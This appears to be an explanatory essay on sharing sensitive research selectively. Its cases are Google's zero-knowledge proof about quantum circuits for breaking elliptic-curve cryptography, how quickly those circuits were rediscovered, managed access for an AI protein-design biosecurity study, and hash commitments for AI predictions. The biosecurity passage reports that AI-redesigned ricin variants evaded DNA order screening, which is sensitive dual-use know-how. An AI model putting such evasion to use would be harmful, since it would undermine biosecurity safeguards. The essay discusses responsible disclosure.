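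Google used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example in which a public program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof lets others verify that somebody ran this program honestly and got 5, without learning whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

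In Google's version, the secret input was a circuit. The public program ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, checked every answer, and counted the qubits and gates. A circuit wrong for more than 1% of inputs would have had less than one chance in 10^39 of passing. The program generated the tests from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose tests it would pass. Shor's algorithm tolerates the few errors that might remain.

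The circuit performs only one step of the attack, called point addition, but that step accounts for most of the computation. The smaller of Google's two circuits uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Looking up stored values adds about 0.2 million, and the attack repeats the whole step 28 times, for a total of about 81 million gates, within the announced limit of 90 million. Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that the proof also revealed two facts about their general approach, but other researchers already used both.

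### How long the circuits stayed secret

Within three weeks, Trail of Bits, a security company, had produced a false proof that Google's checking program accepted. It seemed to show a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google repaired the software fault that allowed this, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs don't remove the need for trust. People have to trust the programmers and the software instead of the scientists' word.

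*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gave full designs that nearly matched Google's. They needed about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The secret had lasted two months after the announcement, about as long as outsiders reportedly took to rediscover chain of thought once they could use GPT-3.

Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement about a year earlier, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) admits the team had not expected the secret to last the year. Four months before announcing the proofs, they had published a better way to multiply on a quantum computer for a different purpose. Multiplication is the part of point addition that uses the most computing resources, so anyone who read both papers could work out the main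 idea.

Gidney would have expected the secret to come out soon even without that clue. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists can help them find it. Criminals also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." Aaronson had also predicted a quick rediscovery. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he reported that the cryptographers he most respected had again told him that publishing was right. One of his readers recalled that when the discoverers of a 2017 attack on ordinary encryption held back the details, somebody else reconstructed it within a week.

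Google's announcement also prompted an open competition to design better circuits. More than 100 people took part, many using AI agents. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was half of Google's. The contest task was slightly easier than the full attack, but a version adapted to the full attack still used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits. By November, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) could cite open designs for the whole attack that needed only 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, though they used more qubits than Google's smaller design.

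The proof gave outsiders good evidence from the first day that the attack needed far fewer resources than they had thought, and Schrottenloher later confirmed this. But the proof established only that Google's figure was an upper limit. Anyone who took that figure for the minimum would have been badly wrong within four months.

Google's announcement worked poorly as a way of keeping the method secret. Nobody knows how long the circuits would have stayed private if Google had said nothing, but the announcement probably shortened the time. Proof that a laboratory had a much more efficient way to train AI would attract far more attention than a result in quantum computing, and rival AI laboratories have much more money to spend on searching for the method than quantum computing groups do.

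### AI-designed proteins and DNA orders

Companies that sell custom DNA screen orders for sequences that could be used to make something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, tested whether AI could get around this screening. They used AI tools to redesign the poison ricin so that its sequence looked different. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the potentially harmful ones passed.

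In October 2023, researchers brought a paper to a workshop on how generative protein design tools could get past DNA companies' biosecurity screening. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised them that they probably didn't want to distribute it. The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw keep it quiet until somebody has fixed it. They worked confidentially with DNA companies and biosecurity organisations for ten months to improve the screening, and waited to publish until the improvements were widely in use. *Science* published the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in October 2025.

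The public learned that AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the screening software and that companies had improved the software in response, but the most sensitive data and code remain under managed access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the process. A scientist applies to a nonprofit called IBBIS, giving their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this indefinitely.

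In 2012 the American biosecurity board wanted to share the bird flu papers selectively, but nobody had a system ready. Microsoft believes that *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse a tiered system for sharing research selectively. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes extending managed access from findings to the AI tools themselves.

Outsiders without access have to trust the authors and the committee about how well the improved screening works. But qualified scientists with no connection to Microsoft can check it, which they could not do with the botulinum toxin. The work also has a limit unrelated to secrecy: the researchers tested the proteins only on computers, so passing the screening did not prove that a redesigned toxin would still be poisonous.

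Because of the delay, anyone relying on the public record before October 2025 would have thought the screening was more reliable than it had been in 2023. The delay was still reasonable, because the people who could fix the problem knew about it and were fixing it.

### Which methods suit a capability critique

Managed access worked for the protein study because everyone who received the details wanted to close the gap, and publishing became safer once they had. With a capability critique, closing the gap is the harm researchers are trying to prevent, so they can't wait for a fix that would make publishing safer.

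A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement that a program can check, and no program can reliably judge whether an informal argument about the future of AI is sound. The exception would be a critique that its author could turn into a mathematical theorem, such as one stating that networks of a certain kind can never perform a certain task. The author could then hide the proof but would have to publish the theorem, and builders would learn from it what to change.

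A trusted reader is more promising for someone like Kaj Sotala, who was afraid to list the abilities that AI lacks. A reader who doesn't build AI could study the list and report how much it changed their forecast, without repeating any of it. This would not help Steven Byrnes, who doesn't want to talk developers out of working on language models, because a respected reader's endorsement could do that, as could any other method that made the conclusion more convincing.

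For researchers who are willing to share a prediction but not the reasons behind it, the easiest option is to publish the prediction with a cryptographic hash of the reasons. For example, a researcher could predict that the best language models will still fail at a certain kind of task in three years, and post a hash of the argument. If the prediction comes true and the researcher then publishes the argument, readers can check that it was written before the outcome was known.

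How much a public prediction helps depends on how specific it is. "Language models will not make a major scientific discovery by 2030" reveals almost nothing useful to builders, but it could follow from many different arguments, so if it came true, that would be weak evidence for the hidden one. A prediction that names the exact kind of puzzle the models will fail, and the size at which they will start failing, would test the argument much better, but it would also reveal to builders most of what the researcher was trying to hide.
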